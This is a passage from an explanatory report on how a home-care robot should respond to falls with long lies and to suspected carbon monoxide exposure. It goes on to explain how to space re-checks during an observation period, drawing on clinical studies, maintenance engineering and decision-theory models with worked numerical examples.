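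The most detailed figures come from Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*. They followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and asked about every fall. Sixty-six people fell a total of 265 times, and they were alone for 82% of the falls. Fifty-three of the 66 were unable to get up without help at least once, and 20 (30%) had at least one "long lie", meaning an hour or more on the floor. Long lies followed 15% of all falls. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long lie, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 31.

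Those who had a long lie were also more likely to have a serious injury. This does not prove that lying on the floor caused the injury, since a broken hip can keep someone on the floor. The link to early death is also uncertain. *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently* states that even uninjured people are more likely to die within six months of a long lie, but the plan for the Yorkshire study calls the evidence on deaths inconclusive.

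### Muscle breakdown after a long lie

Doctors detect rhabdomyolysis, the breakdown of muscle, with a blood test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. *The Study of Rhabdomyolysis in the Elderly* (Wongrakpanich, Kallis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 167 patients over 65 with high creatine kinase levels and found that falls were the most common cause. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* reports that falls cause 56.9% of cases and that 68.9% of older patients with rhabdomyolysis develop a kidney injury in hospital.

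These figures describe people who already had severe muscle breakdown, so they don't show that most long lies damage the kidneys. In *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie*, Walters and Baxter examined the records of 370 patients aged over 80 who came to a Southampton hospital after a fall and a long lie. Only 15 (4%) triggered an alert for kidney injury. Of the 242 who had the enzyme test, 146 had a normal result, although Walters and Baxter conclude that most patients with a documented long lie had a raised level.

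Walters and Baxter found no strong correlation between time on the floor and the enzyme level. Time may matter less than expected in people this old, who have less muscle to damage. Poor records could also hide a real effect. Sixty of the 370 patients had no recorded time, and many of the other times must have been guesses by someone who was confused, in pain or not there. Random errors in those times would make any link with the enzyme level look weaker than it is.

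The visible signs of rhabdomyolysis are muscle pain and dark, tea-coloured urine, according to *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults*. By the time the urine darkens, myoglobin has already reached the kidneys. If someone gets up after 90 minutes on the floor and feels well, the robot can usefully ask about their urine the next morning, but it should not rely on that alone. It should also contact an advice line the same day and report how long they were down, so a clinician can decide whether they need a blood test.

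### Alarms that nobody pressed

Most people in Fleming and Brayne's study had a way to call for help, such as a pendant or a bell. In 141 falls, a person with an alarm was alone and unable to get up, and in 113 of these (80%) they did not use it. Thirty-eight of the 141 falls led to more than an hour on the floor, and in 37 of those the person did not use the alarm.

Other papers tend to repeat the second figure, 97%, but it does not show how much an alarm helps. Comparing falls with and without a call is a better way to judge that. At least 37 of the 113 falls without a call, or about a third, led to a long lie, compared with one or possibly two of the 28 falls with a call. In the one certain case with a call, a care home resident took over an hour to crawl round the bed to the bell. Even this comparison probably overstates the alarm's benefit, since people who could reach and press it may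 have been in better condition.

People gave many reasons for not calling. One wanted to get up without help and was annoyed at needing any. Another was afraid of being taken to hospital. A third had left the pendant on the bedside table and lay on the floor all night, and a fourth had a pendant that did not work after a power cut. A robot that calls by itself would help the third person. It would override the choice of the first two, so it should at least say whom it is calling and, if there is no sign of injury, offer to call a neighbour before an ambulance.

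Later evidence from video is more encouraging but very limited. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed 26 filmed falls by three frail older people in a setting with staff on call. The three used an alarm in 14 of the falls, on average 70 seconds after landing. They spent 11 minutes on the floor when they used it and 28 minutes when they were alone and did not. With so few falls, this difference could easily be due to chance.

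### Timing the floor

A person who cannot get up needs someone's help whatever else is wrong, so the robot should call a neighbour or relative within minutes, and an ambulance if nobody can come or there is any sign of injury. Ambulance services often give such calls a low priority, and response times for them have risen significantly in England. Watching for an hour before calling would lengthen a wait that may already be long.

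If the person has been down for hours, the robot should also call for help before anyone lifts them. INSARAG and ANZCOR both count body weight as a crushing force, so lifting the person is a kind of release from crushing. The robot should ask the call handler whether the person may drink. Handlers usually advise against it in case a broken hip needs surgery, but the plan for the Yorkshire study points out that most people who fall need no operation and that going without water may harm their kidneys.

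Time on the floor is one of the few medical facts that a robot can record better than a person can. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor*, a simple heat sensor detected all 20 episodes in which someone lay down for at least 20 seconds. It detected half of them immediately and the slowest after 25 seconds, which is a trivial error given that hospital records often don't include the time on the floor.

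If the robot did not see the fall, it should report a range for how long the person may have been down. Suppose it finds someone on the bathroom floor at seven in the morning and last saw them standing at eleven at night. They may have been there for five minutes or eight hours, and they may not know which. The robot should tell the ambulance crew when it last saw them standing and when it found them, and act as if they had been down for the full eight hours.

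## Carbon monoxide exposure

Carbon monoxide, like the pressure of a hard floor on muscle, does more harm the longer a person stays where they are, but nobody can see or smell it. Fuel gives off the gas when it burns with too little air, so it can come from a faulty heater, a blocked flue, a charcoal grill or a petrol generator in the garage. If a robot watches and waits while the source is running, the person breathes in more of the gas.

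### What the gas does to the body

Haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, binds carbon monoxide about 220 times as strongly as it binds oxygen, according to *Diagnosis of carbon monoxide exposure in clinical research and practice*. A small amount of the gas in the air can therefore take up a large share of the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. Doctors call haemoglobin with the gas attached carboxyhaemoglobin, and measure it as a percentage of all haemoglobin.

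Carbon monoxide also stops cells from using the oxygen they receive. According to the US CDC's *Clinical Guidance for Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Following Disasters and Severe Weather*, this mainly affects the heart and brain, which need the most oxygen. This effect on cells helps explain why the level of carbon monoxide in the blood is a poor guide to how ill someone is.

The first symptoms are headache, tiredness, breathlessness, nausea and dizziness. The *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet* from CPSC, the American regulator for consumer products, compares them to flu without the fever. Confusion, vomiting, loss of coordination and unconsciousness follow at higher doses. When the gas builds up quickly, for example from a generator indoors, people can become confused and lose control of their muscles without having the milder symptoms first.

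According to Merck Manuals' *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, judgement fails as the dose rises, and many victims cannot get themselves out. A poisoned person who tells the robot "I'm just tired" may believe it. New confusion is a useful trigger for escalation after a head injury, but if the robot waits for confusion in a case of carbon monoxide exposure, the person may no longer be able to walk to the door.

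Suppose, using invented figures, that someone sitting near a faulty heater has a headache at eight o'clock and a carboxyhaemoglobin level of 10%, rising by 6 percentage points an hour. If the person stays there while the robot checks every half hour and waits for a clearer sign, the level reaches 28% by eleven. If the person goes outside at eight, it falls to about 7% by eleven, even without treatment.

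### Fresh air first

When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, CPSC tells people to do the following:

1. Move outside to fresh air immediately, without looking for the source.
2. Call the emergency services.
3. Count heads to check that everyone is out, and stay out until the emergency services allow people back in.

Medical assessment comes after these steps. CPSC similarly advises people who have symptoms but no alarm, or whose alarm is silent, to leave, call the fire department from a neighbour's home, and contact a doctor promptly.

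A robot can call for help while telling people to leave, so neither step has to wait. Moving someone away from carbon monoxide does not carry the danger of lifting a weight off a crushed limb. The CPSC warns that a generator can fill a house or garage with lethal levels of the gas even with doors and windows open, so opening a window is not a substitute for leaving.

The robot should ask the neighbour to meet the person outside, because anyone who came in to sit with them would breathe the gas too. It should also tell the call handler that it suspects carbon monoxide, because the crew may need protection. The German *S2k guideline diagnosis and treatment of carbon monoxide poisoning* says firefighters must wear breathing protection if they detect or suspect the gas.

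If the person cannot walk, the robot should call for help at once and say which room they are in. If the person refuses to leave, the robot should still call, because poor judgement is a symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning.

### How quickly the gas leaves the blood

Once the person is in clean air, the carboxyhaemoglobin level halves over each fixed period, called the half-life. Breathing pure oxygen shortens the half-life, and so does hyperbaric oxygen, which is breathed in a chamber at well above normal air pressure.

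| What the person breathes | Approximate half-life | Share left after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air | 5 hours | 87% |
| Oxygen through a mask | 85 minutes | 61% |
| Oxygen in a pressure chamber | 20 minutes | 13% |

These half-lives come from *Clinical Policy* (Shih, Tomaszewski and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the American College of Emergency Physicians. The half-life given for a hyperbaric chamber is probably too short. *Carboxyhemoglobin half-life during hyperbaric oxygen in a patient with lung dysfunction* (2017) traces a similar, often-quoted figure of 23 minutes to two healthy volunteers. In 12 poisoned patients, the half-life in a chamber was 43 minutes, which would leave 38% of the initial carboxyhemoglobin after an hour.

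The carbon monoxide level in the blood falls so quickly that a late test can make a serious exposure look mild. Suppose someone leaves a room full of the gas at 8 p.m. and breathes ordinary air until 11 p.m., when an ambulance crew gives them oxygen. The hospital takes blood 85 minutes later and finds a level of 8%. Those 85 minutes are one half-life on oxygen, so the level at 11 p.m. was 16%. The three hours before that were 0.6 of a half-life in air, so the level at 8 p.m. was 16 × 2^0.6, or about 24%.

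The test therefore shows a third of the original level. CDC regards a level above 2% in a non-smoker, or above 9% in a smoker, as strong support for the diagnosis. If this person smokes, a doctor who doesn't know the times could attribute a level of 8% to cigarettes.

The calculation is approximate because people clear the gas at different rates. Weaver, Hopkins and colleagues (2002), in *Hyperbaric Oxygen for Acute Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, measured the gas's half-life in 83 patients on oxygen. The average was 85 minutes, but half-lives of 55 or 115 minutes were not unusual. In the example, the 8 p.m. level would have been 35% with a half-life of 55 minutes and 20% with a half-life of 115 minutes.

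A robot can help by recording when the person left the gas and when they started on oxygen. If it has a gas sensor, it can also report the concentration in the room and how long the person was there. These records remain available after the carbon monoxide level in the person's blood has fallen.

### Why a pulse oximeter can read normal

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. *The pulse oximetry gap in carbon monoxide poisoning* explains that ordinary oximeters use two wavelengths and calculate their readings as if all the haemoglobin were normal. They cannot distinguish carboxyhaemoglobin, which carries carbon monoxide, from haemoglobin carrying oxygen, so they count much of the carboxyhaemoglobin as oxygenated. If 30% of someone's haemoglobin carries carbon monoxide and 67% carries oxygen, the oximeter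 may still show a figure above 90%.

*Pulse oximetry in severe carbon monoxide poisoning* (1998) compared pulse oximeter readings with laboratory tests in 30 patients whose carboxyhaemoglobin levels were above 25%. The oximeter consistently overestimated the oxygen in their blood, and its readings did not correlate with their carbon monoxide levels.

A robot with an ordinary oximeter should therefore ignore a normal reading if carbon monoxide is possible, just as it should ignore a normal pulse in the foot when a leg is swelling. Some fingertip devices use more wavelengths and can estimate carboxyhaemoglobin, but even with one of these, the robot should get the person outside before taking a reading.

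### Illness that appears weeks later

The early danger is that the person will die or suffer brain damage from lack of oxygen. Even people who seem to have recovered can later develop new brain problems, called delayed neurological effects. These range from poor memory and concentration to depression, psychosis, seizures and movement problems like those of Parkinson's disease.

Doctors don't fully understand why carbon monoxide can cause delayed injuries. One theory is that the gas triggers chemical damage and inflammation in myelin, the fatty coating around nerve fibres, and that this damage continues after the gas has gone.

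Shih and colleagues put the onset at 2 to 40 days after exposure. *Management of Acute Intoxication with Carbon Monoxide*, a position statement by Polish toxicologists, gives a typical range of 27 to 270 days. The two ranges barely overlap, so neither supports a firm date after which the person is safe.

Estimates of how often these effects occur vary even more. *Delayed Postanoxic Encephalopathy Following Acute Carbon Monoxide Poisoning* (Aallam, Nfaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 1% to 47% of patients. *Effectiveness of Initial Troponin I and Brain Natriuretic Peptide Levels as Biomarkers* covers one of the larger groups, in which 171 of 967 patients (17.7%) at two university hospitals had delayed effects. Testing patients' memory will find more cases than counting only those who come back to hospital, and specialist centres see the worst poisonings. The risk for someone who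 had a mild headache and left the house quickly is probably well below 17.7%.

Shih and colleagues list several risk factors, including loss of consciousness, an age of 36 or over, exposure for 24 hours or more and a carboxyhaemoglobin level of at least 25%. The role of carboxyhaemoglobin is disputed, because an Australian trial found no link between its level and the outcome, even after adjusting for when the level was measured.

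### The hyperbaric oxygen trials

Everyone with carbon monoxide poisoning should receive oxygen. Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether giving it in a pressure chamber prevents lasting harm to the brain, and the best-known trials have had conflicting results.

Scheinkestel, Bailey and colleagues studied patients in Melbourne (*Hyperbaric or normobaric oxygen for acute carbon monoxide poisoning*, 1999). Weaver and colleagues ran their trial in Salt Lake City. Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2018) assesses two French trials that Annane and others published together in 2011.

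| | Scheinkestel | Weaver | Annane, trial A | Annane, trial B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 191, mild to severe | 152 with symptoms | 179 who briefly lost consciousness | 206 in a coma |
| Chamber group | 3 to 6 daily sessions | 3 sessions within 24 hours | 1 session | 2 sessions |
| Comparison group | Oxygen at normal pressure | Oxygen at normal pressure | Oxygen at normal pressure | 1 session |
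| Sham sessions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result (chamber group first) | Needed extra treatment: 28% v 15% | Cognitive problems at six weeks: 25.0% v 46.1% | Full recovery at one month: 58% v 61% | Full recovery at one month: 47% v 68% |

In a sham session, the patient sits in the chamber without the high-pressure treatment, so they don't know which group they are in.

Scheinkestel and colleagues found no benefit from hyperbaric oxygen and possible harm. All five patients with delayed effects had received it, but that group was larger, and all five would have been in it about one time in 20 if the treatment made no difference. Only 46% of patients came back after a month, so the trial is weak evidence about delayed effects. It is better evidence about patients' condition at the end of treatment, when the hyperbaric group did worse on a learning test.

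Weaver and colleagues had six-week test results for 97% of their patients. Their figures suggest that treating five people prevents one case of cognitive problems. At 12 months, 18.4% of the treated group and 32.9% of the comparison group had cognitive problems. Signs of damage to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, were more common in the comparison group at the start (15% v 4%). After adjusting for this and other factors, the researchers still found a benefit, but it was less certain.

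There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Of 332 eligible patients, 180 did not take part. The researchers also stopped the trial early because the chamber seemed to work, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate a benefit. Average scores across the tests did not differ significantly between the groups. Core EM's *Hyperbaric oxygen for acute carbon monoxide poisoning*, a review for emergency doctors, also points out that the main result covered all cognitive problems, and that the groups did not differ in delayed ones alone.

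The French trials are weaker evidence. Patients knew which treatment they had received, and 14% to 21% of each group dropped out of follow-up. Enrollment stopped at 385 of a planned 970 patients after an interim analysis found no benefit in trial A and likely harm in trial B. Everyone in trial B had at least one chamber session, so the trial can't show whether patients in a coma do better with none.

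The amount of ordinary oxygen given may explain part of the disagreement. The Melbourne comparison group received it for at least three days, and the Salt Lake City group for an average of about seven hours. A chamber might help only when ordinary oxygen treatment is short. The patients also differed, as 69% of the Melbourne patients had attempted suicide, compared with 31% in Salt Lake City.

If the chamber helps, it probably does so by limiting damage inside cells rather than by removing the gas faster. *Carbon monoxide poisoning in the 21st century* reports that a chamber session usually takes at least two hours to arrange, by which time oxygen from a mask has removed over 60% of the gas. In Weaver and colleagues' trial, the average blood level had fallen from 25% at the first test to between 4% and 5% when patients entered the chamber.

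In its latest policy, approved in January 2025, the American College of Emergency Physicians advises that hyperbaric oxygen may benefit selected patients with symptoms, depending on how severe the symptoms are and how far away the chamber is. This is only a Level C recommendation, the College's weakest grade. Shih and colleagues conclude that any benefit is modest and mainly to memory, and warn that some patients would have to travel more than 50 miles and could get worse on the way. The CDC is more favourable and calls hyperbaric oxygen the treatment of choice in pregnancy.

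The dispute over hyperbaric oxygen doesn't affect what the robot should do at home. Doctors on both sides give oxygen as soon as they can, and a robot cannot judge who needs a hyperbaric chamber. It should get the person out, call for help, and report any loss of consciousness or pregnancy it knows about.

### Follow-up over weeks

Normal results from a few hours of checks are almost no evidence against delayed effects. Suppose 1,000 people leave hospital after carbon monoxide poisoning, and 177 of them will later have delayed effects. If these effects take at least two days to appear, four hours of checks will find none of the 177, so someone who passes them all still has a 17.7% chance of delayed effects.

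During an observation period, the robot checks often because a sign could mean the person needs treatment within hours, while follow-up is meant to notice a slow change and connect it with an exposure the person may have stopped thinking about. Otherwise, a family doctor who sees a forgetful, depressed patient in March may not ask about a faulty heater in February.

The CDC advises hospitals to warn every patient about delayed effects at discharge and to examine them again after two weeks. That is too early for many cases, since half of the delayed effects in the Melbourne trial appeared 40 days or more after treatment began. Gao, Wei and Yang (2024), in *Clinical factors for delayed neuropsychiatric sequelae from acute carbon monoxide poisoning*, followed fully recovered patients for six weeks, by telephone and in clinics. A robot could record the date of exposure and ask about memory, mood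 and walking for at least six weeks.

Casual conversation may not reveal cognitive problems. Weaver and colleagues' patients who had them could talk and manage everyday tasks normally, but struggled with work that needed memory, planning or concentration. The robot should therefore also ask someone who knows the person well, and look for changes such as unpaid bills or missed appointments. If it finds a change, it should arrange a medical appointment and mention the poisoning. If the person has a seizure or becomes suddenly confused, it should call an ambulance.

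### A gas sensor or more questions

Symptoms cannot reliably identify carbon monoxide poisoning. *Evaluation of a Portable Blood Gas Analyzer for Prehospital Triage* notes that they form no recognisable pattern and that the stress of a fire can produce similar ones. A headache on a winter evening could come from a cold, a long day or carbon monoxide from a heater, and the robot can't tell which by asking again half an hour later.

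An electrochemical sensor measures carbon monoxide directly by producing a small current when exposed to the gas. These sensors are relatively inexpensive and are accurate when calibrated, according to *Assessing Exposures to Household Air Pollution in Public Health Research*, though other gases can affect the reading.

The sensor can also give a warning before symptoms begin. CPSC says most people notice no symptoms during long exposure to concentrations up to about 70 parts per million. At sustained concentrations above 150 to 200 parts per million, people may become disoriented, lose consciousness or die.

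We can compare the sensor and the questions using invented figures and the harm units from the head-injury example. Suppose carbon monoxide causes 0.5% of headaches in homes with a heater running. A poisoning does 1,000 units of harm if the robot misses it, 500 if it detects it late and 100 if it detects it early. Leaving the house and calling for help adds 20 units. Repeated questions detect half of the poisonings, all of them late, cause false alarms in 5% of other cases and add 1 unit for the disturbance. A sensor detects 95% of poisonings early and causes false alarms in 1% of other cases.

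| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 |
| Leave and call every time | 20.5 |
| Ask repeatedly | 5.8 |
| Use a gas sensor | 1.0 |

In this example, asking questions is slightly worse than doing nothing, just as checks that detect nothing are in the head-injury example. Better questions would not help much, because they detect the poisoning only after it has affected the person. Even if they detected 80% of poisonings, the expected harm would be about 5.1. The sensor reduces expected harm by 4 units each time someone has a headache, so a cheap one would be worth fitting.

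A robot's sensor measures only the air around the robot. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* describes hotel poisonings in which the source was several floors away, and notes that the gas passes through plasterboard. A robot charging in the kitchen could miss gas in an upstairs bedroom. Its sensor should therefore supplement, not replace, fixed alarms, which CPSC recommends on every level of the home and outside sleeping areas. Sensors also wear out, and an alarm's test button checks the circuitry, not the sensor's accuracy.

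A normal sensor reading does not prove that the person is safe. Someone may have opened a window or turned off the heater ten minutes earlier, and carbon monoxide clears from the air much faster than from the blood. The robot should still ask about symptoms and whether anyone else at home feels ill, because CDC treats similar complaints in several people as a clue to carbon monoxide poisoning. If the symptoms fit and there is a possible source, everyone should leave even if the sensor reads zero. A robot that sees a charcoal grill or a generator running indoors shouldn't wait for a reading.

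### When an observation period can begin

An observation period makes sense only if the cause of the harm has stopped. After the fall from the step stool, a bleed might still grow, but staying on the sofa would not cause one.

The head-injury calculation does not apply while a faulty heater is still running. Someone who was unharmed at eight o'clock may be poisoned by ten because the robot watched instead of calling for help. Waiting increases both the chance of an injury and the harm from a late call, and checking more often does not stop either increase.

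The same condition applies to other accidents. A wardrobe still resting on a thigh, a hard floor under someone who cannot get up and a cleaning chemical still on the skin can all continue to cause injury. Before it starts watching, the robot should check whether anything is still harming the person. If so, it should call for help and get the cause removed, in whichever order is safest. With carbon monoxide, getting the person to fresh air comes first, but with a crushed thigh, the robot should call before the weight is lifted.

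The robot also needs good evidence that the exposure has ended. Switching off the heater is not enough, because gas may remain in the house or come from another source. CPSC tells people to leave and call again if the alarm goes off within 24 hours of their return. Anyone with symptoms needs prompt medical attention, even if they feel better outside. The robot should therefore start observing the person at home only after the emergency services have declared the house safe and a clinician has agreed that the person can stay there.

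## When to check again and when to stop watching

Once nothing is still harming the person and there are no red flags, the robot can start an observation period. It then has to decide how often to re-check and when to stop watching. Both decisions depend on the treatable window, because a check helps only if it leaves enough time for treatment.

### Fitting checks into the treatable window

Suppose a bleed has a treatable window of 90 minutes, and treatment starts 40 minutes after the robot calls. The robot then has 50 minutes to notice the first sign after it appears, which may be at any point between two checks. If the robot checks every two hours, the chance that a check falls within those 50 minutes is 50/120, or 42%. If it checks every half hour, at least one check always falls within them, and two do in two-thirds of cases.

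A check can also miss a sign. Suppose each check catches 80% of the people who have a sign, and a miss at one check doesn't make a miss at the next more likely. Two-hourly checks then find 0.42 × 0.8, or about 33%, of bleeds in time. With half-hourly checks, a third of people get one useful check and two-thirds get two, so the share found in time is (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.96), or about 91%.

The assumption that misses are independent is doubtful. Someone who plays down a headache at nine will probably play it down at half past nine, and a person who has answered "What day is it?" three times may repeat the answer even when confused. In the table's "half repeat" column, the check always misses 10% of people with a bleed, and it misses the others only by chance.

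| Time between checks | Chance of a check in the 50 minutes | Found, independent misses | Found, half repeat | Found, all repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 42% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 83% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |

Checking every half hour instead of every two hours helps a great deal in every column. Shortening the interval further, to ten minutes, helps only to the extent that misses are independent. If a check that misses an injury once will miss it every time, the extra checks disturb the person without detecting any more injuries, so the robot would do better to add a different kind of check or ask a neighbour to look.

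A hospital ward can leave longer gaps between checks than a home can, because treatment can start sooner. If ward staff could start treatment 20 minutes after noticing a sign, a check in the first 70 of the 90 minutes would be early enough, and two-hourly checks would fall in that period 58% of the time. A robot that copied the ward's two-hourly checks in a home would therefore give less protection.

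### How engineers space inspections

Maintenance engineers have a similar problem with machines. A worn bearing may start to vibrate weeks before it seizes. Engineers call the time from the first detectable fault to the breakdown the P-F interval (potential failure to functional failure). Their basic rule is to inspect at gaps shorter than this interval, commonly half of it, which gives them two chances to find the fault. They also subtract the time needed for the repair, just as the robot subtracts the 40 minutes before treatment. For the robot, half of the 50 usable minutes would mean a check every 25 minutes.

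The delay-time model, a standard model in maintenance research, allows the gap between fault and breakdown to vary. An average gap can obscure how little time the people at most risk have. If half of all bleeds leave 20 usable minutes and half leave 80, the average is still 50. Half-hourly checks with independent misses would find 98% of the slower bleeds but only 53% of the faster ones, or 76% overall. If every bleed left 50 minutes, the same checks would find 91%. The robot should therefore base its schedule on a short window rather than an average one.

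How often to inspect a machine also depends on how it fails. In *Finite Horizon Decision Timing with Partially Observable Poisson Processes*, Ludkovski and Sezer (2011) discuss a machine whose wear is hidden, so its owner has to decide when to replace it based on its failures. They suggest that continuous monitoring may be preferable if major breakdowns are possible, while a check at the end of each day may be enough in other cases. An arterial bleed is more like the first case, and a slow bleed from a vein is more like the second.

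### Weighing a check against a delay

The treatable window gives a longest safe interval, but it doesn't tell the robot whether frequent checks are worth the disturbance. For that we need three quantities:

- *c*, the harm done by one check
- *h*, the onset hazard per hour
- *d*, the extra harm from each hour that an injury goes unnoticed

If the robot checks every *T* hours, the checks do *c*/*T* units of harm per hour. New injuries begin at a rate of *h* per hour and wait *T*/2 hours on average for the next check, which adds *hdT*/2. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal:

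*T* = √(2*c*/(*hd*))

The best interval between checks doubles if the onset hazard falls to a quarter of its earlier value. It also doubles if each check does four times as much harm, perhaps because it wakes the person.

To try the formula, suppose one check does 0.05 units of harm, so 400 checks are as bad as one unneeded ambulance, and each hour of delay does 100 units, matching the 10 percentage points of added risk of death used earlier. The onset hazards below are invented.

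| Hours since first assessment | Onset hazard per hour | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 40 in 10,000 | 30 minutes |
| 2 to 6 | 10 in 10,000 | 1 hour |
| After 6 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 2 hours |

These intervals match NICE's minimum schedule for patients on a ward. However, NICE does not give a falling hazard as its reason, and we could find a hazard to fit almost any schedule in which checks become less frequent. Staff may also check less often at night because patients need sleep. The match shows only that the hospital schedule is sensible if the hazard falls quickly.

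The harm of each check, *c*, should also include false alarms. If one check in 200 leads to an unneeded call that does 20 units of harm, false alarms add an average of 0.1 to *c*. This raises *c* from 0.05 to 0.15 and makes each interval in the table about 1.7 times as long.

The square-root formula assumes that harm grows steadily with delay. A bleed inside the skull may instead do little harm until the spare room runs out, and a great deal soon afterwards. Let *w* be the usable part of the window and *L* the extra harm of finding the bleed after it. When the interval is longer than *w*, the checks miss a share 1 − *w*/*T* of new bleeds, so the total harm per hour is:

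*c*/*T* + *hL*(1 − *w*/*T*) = *hL* + (*c* − *hLw*)/*T*

If *hLw* is greater than *c*, shortening the interval reduces the total until *T* equals *w*. Checking more often than that finds no more bleeds, provided each check is reliable. If *hLw* is smaller than *c*, even one check does more harm than good. The robot should therefore check once per usable window or not at all.

In the worked example, a missed bleed does 1,000 units of harm and a bleed found by watching does 220, including the call, so *L* is 780. With 50 usable minutes and *c* at 0.05, checking is worthwhile when the onset hazard is above about 0.8 in 10,000 per hour. At 3 in 10,000, this formula gives a check every 50 minutes, while the square-root formula gives one every 110 minutes. For a head injury at home, checking every 50 minutes is safer, and every 30 minutes is better still because real checks miss signs.

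### Letting each check set the date of the next

A fixed timetable ignores what the robot learns along the way. Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, study an observer who chooses when to look. In their model, a harmful event either will happen at some unknown time or will never happen. The observer can take readings of a changing quantity, such as a vital sign, that is related to when the event will come. At any moment, the observer can stop and predict either "event" or "no event". The total loss has five parts:

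- a loss for predicting no event when one is coming
- a loss for a false alarm
- a loss that grows with the time taken to decide
- a loss if the event happens before the observer has decided
- a fixed loss for each reading

The observer's belief is the current probability that the event is coming. It is easiest to follow as odds:

odds now = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the readings × chance of no event so far if one is coming

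The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the readings are if an event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the chance of a dangerous bleed starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. At nine o'clock the person answers slowly, which is twice as common in people with a bleed as in people without one, so the odds double to 2 to 99, or about 2%. If 30% of people with a bleed would have collapsed by ten and this person hasn't, the odds fall to 1.4 to 99, or about 1.4%.

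The belief therefore jumps at each reading and drifts down between readings while nothing happens. Alaa and van der Schaar illustrate the drift with an observer who takes no readings. The observer's belief starts at 50% and drifts towards zero, even though the event is on its way. A robot that only waited for a collapse would likewise calculate a lower and lower risk until the person collapsed.

The paper's further claim that the belief falls on average is wrong. If 10% of bleeds show in the next hour, a person with a 1% risk of a bleed has a 0.1% chance of showing signs, which would raise the risk to 100%. If no signs appear, the risk falls to about 0.9%. The average of these two risks, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 1%. The proof is wrong because it leaves out some of these weights.

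The main theorem doesn't depend on that mistake. It shows that the best plan has what Alaa and van der Schaar call a "rendezvous" structure, in which each reading fixes the date of the next. The proof runs as follows:

1. Divide time into short steps. At each step, the observer either takes a reading or doesn't.
2. Take any two consecutive readings in the best plan. Between them, the observer learns only that the event hasn't happened yet.
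3. The observer could work out at the earlier reading what the belief would be at every later step if nothing happened.
4. The best choice at each of those steps is therefore already known, including the step at which to look again.
5. This holds however short the steps are, so it also holds in continuous time.

The robot can therefore calculate the time of the next re-check as soon as it finishes the current one, and it gains nothing by reconsidering every minute. The theorem assumes that no other information arrives in between, but at home the robot may see the person stumble or hear them vomit. If such a sign is an escalation trigger, the robot should call for help at once. Otherwise, it should treat the sign as a new reading and reschedule the re-check.

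A later check usually reveals more, because an injured person and an uninjured one have had longer to diverge, but the event may happen before the check. In the paper's example, the first reading is most informative after 42 units of time, but half of the coming events have already happened by then. An observer especially concerned about being too late should check sooner. Two people with the same estimated risk may also need checking at different times if one has just given a more worrying answer, because the best time depends on the latest reading as well as the overall belief.

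Designers should not copy the paper's formula for when to raise the alarm. It divides the loss from a missed event by the sum of that loss and the loss from a false alarm, but the paper's own loss function requires the false-alarm loss in the numerator. With a loss of 880 units for a missed bleed and 20 for an unneeded call, the correct threshold is 20/900, or 2.2%, which matches the worked example. The printed formula gives 97.8%, so a robot using it would call only when a bleed was almost certain. The formula for the date of the next reading uses the same threshold and needs the same correction.

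### What a clear period proves

Ludkovski and Sezer point out that even "no news" is informative. How informative it is depends on how soon the injury would have shown itself. If *p* is the starting risk and *s* is the share of injuries that would have shown by now, the remaining risk after a clear period is:

*p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*)

Among 10,000 people with a 1% risk of a bleed, 100 have one. If 90 of the bleeds show within six hours, 10 remain among the 9,910 people who are still well, so staying well for six hours lowers the risk to 0.10%. If only 20 of the bleeds show within 24 hours, 80 remain among 9,980 people, so staying well for a full day lowers the risk only to 0.80%.

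A clear result is also less reassuring if the robot can miss signs of injury. If 90 bleeds cause signs within six hours but the robot notices only 72 of them, the risk after a clear result is 0.28%, nearly three times the 0.10% risk with perfect checks.

A designer therefore needs some idea of how quickly signs of the injury appear before choosing an observation period. Twenty-four hours without signs is strong evidence against a fast bleed but weak evidence against a slow one.

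### When another check is not worth making

The robot can stop checking when the next check would do more harm than it is likely to prevent. This may be because the risk has nearly gone, as it has after six clear hours with the fast injury, or because the remaining risk is spread over a long time. With the slow injury, the 0.80% risk that remains after a day might be spread over the next 29 days. The onset hazard would then be only about 0.1 in 10,000 per hour, well below the 0.8 in 10,000 that would justify frequent checks. The robot should stop the frequent checks, but it should not tell the person that they are in the clear, because they are still almost as likely to have a bleed as before.

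A theorem from October 2026 gives a different reason to stop. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, consider a choice between an option of known value and one of unknown value. The decision-maker measures the unknown value at regular intervals, with some random error each time. The best estimate is the average of the measurements, so each new one changes it less than the last. If σ is the typical size of the error, the most that one more measurement can be worth after *j* measurements is:

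σ/√(2π*j*(*j* + 1))

Waiting is no longer justified once the next measurement is worth less than the penalty for waiting for it minus the highest possible penalty for carrying out a choice now. No later measurement can justify the wait either. In the paper's example, σ is 0.5 and the difference between the penalties is about 0.025. A second measurement can be worth up to 0.14, but a ninth is worth at most 0.0235, so the decision-maker can ignore every measurement after the eighth.

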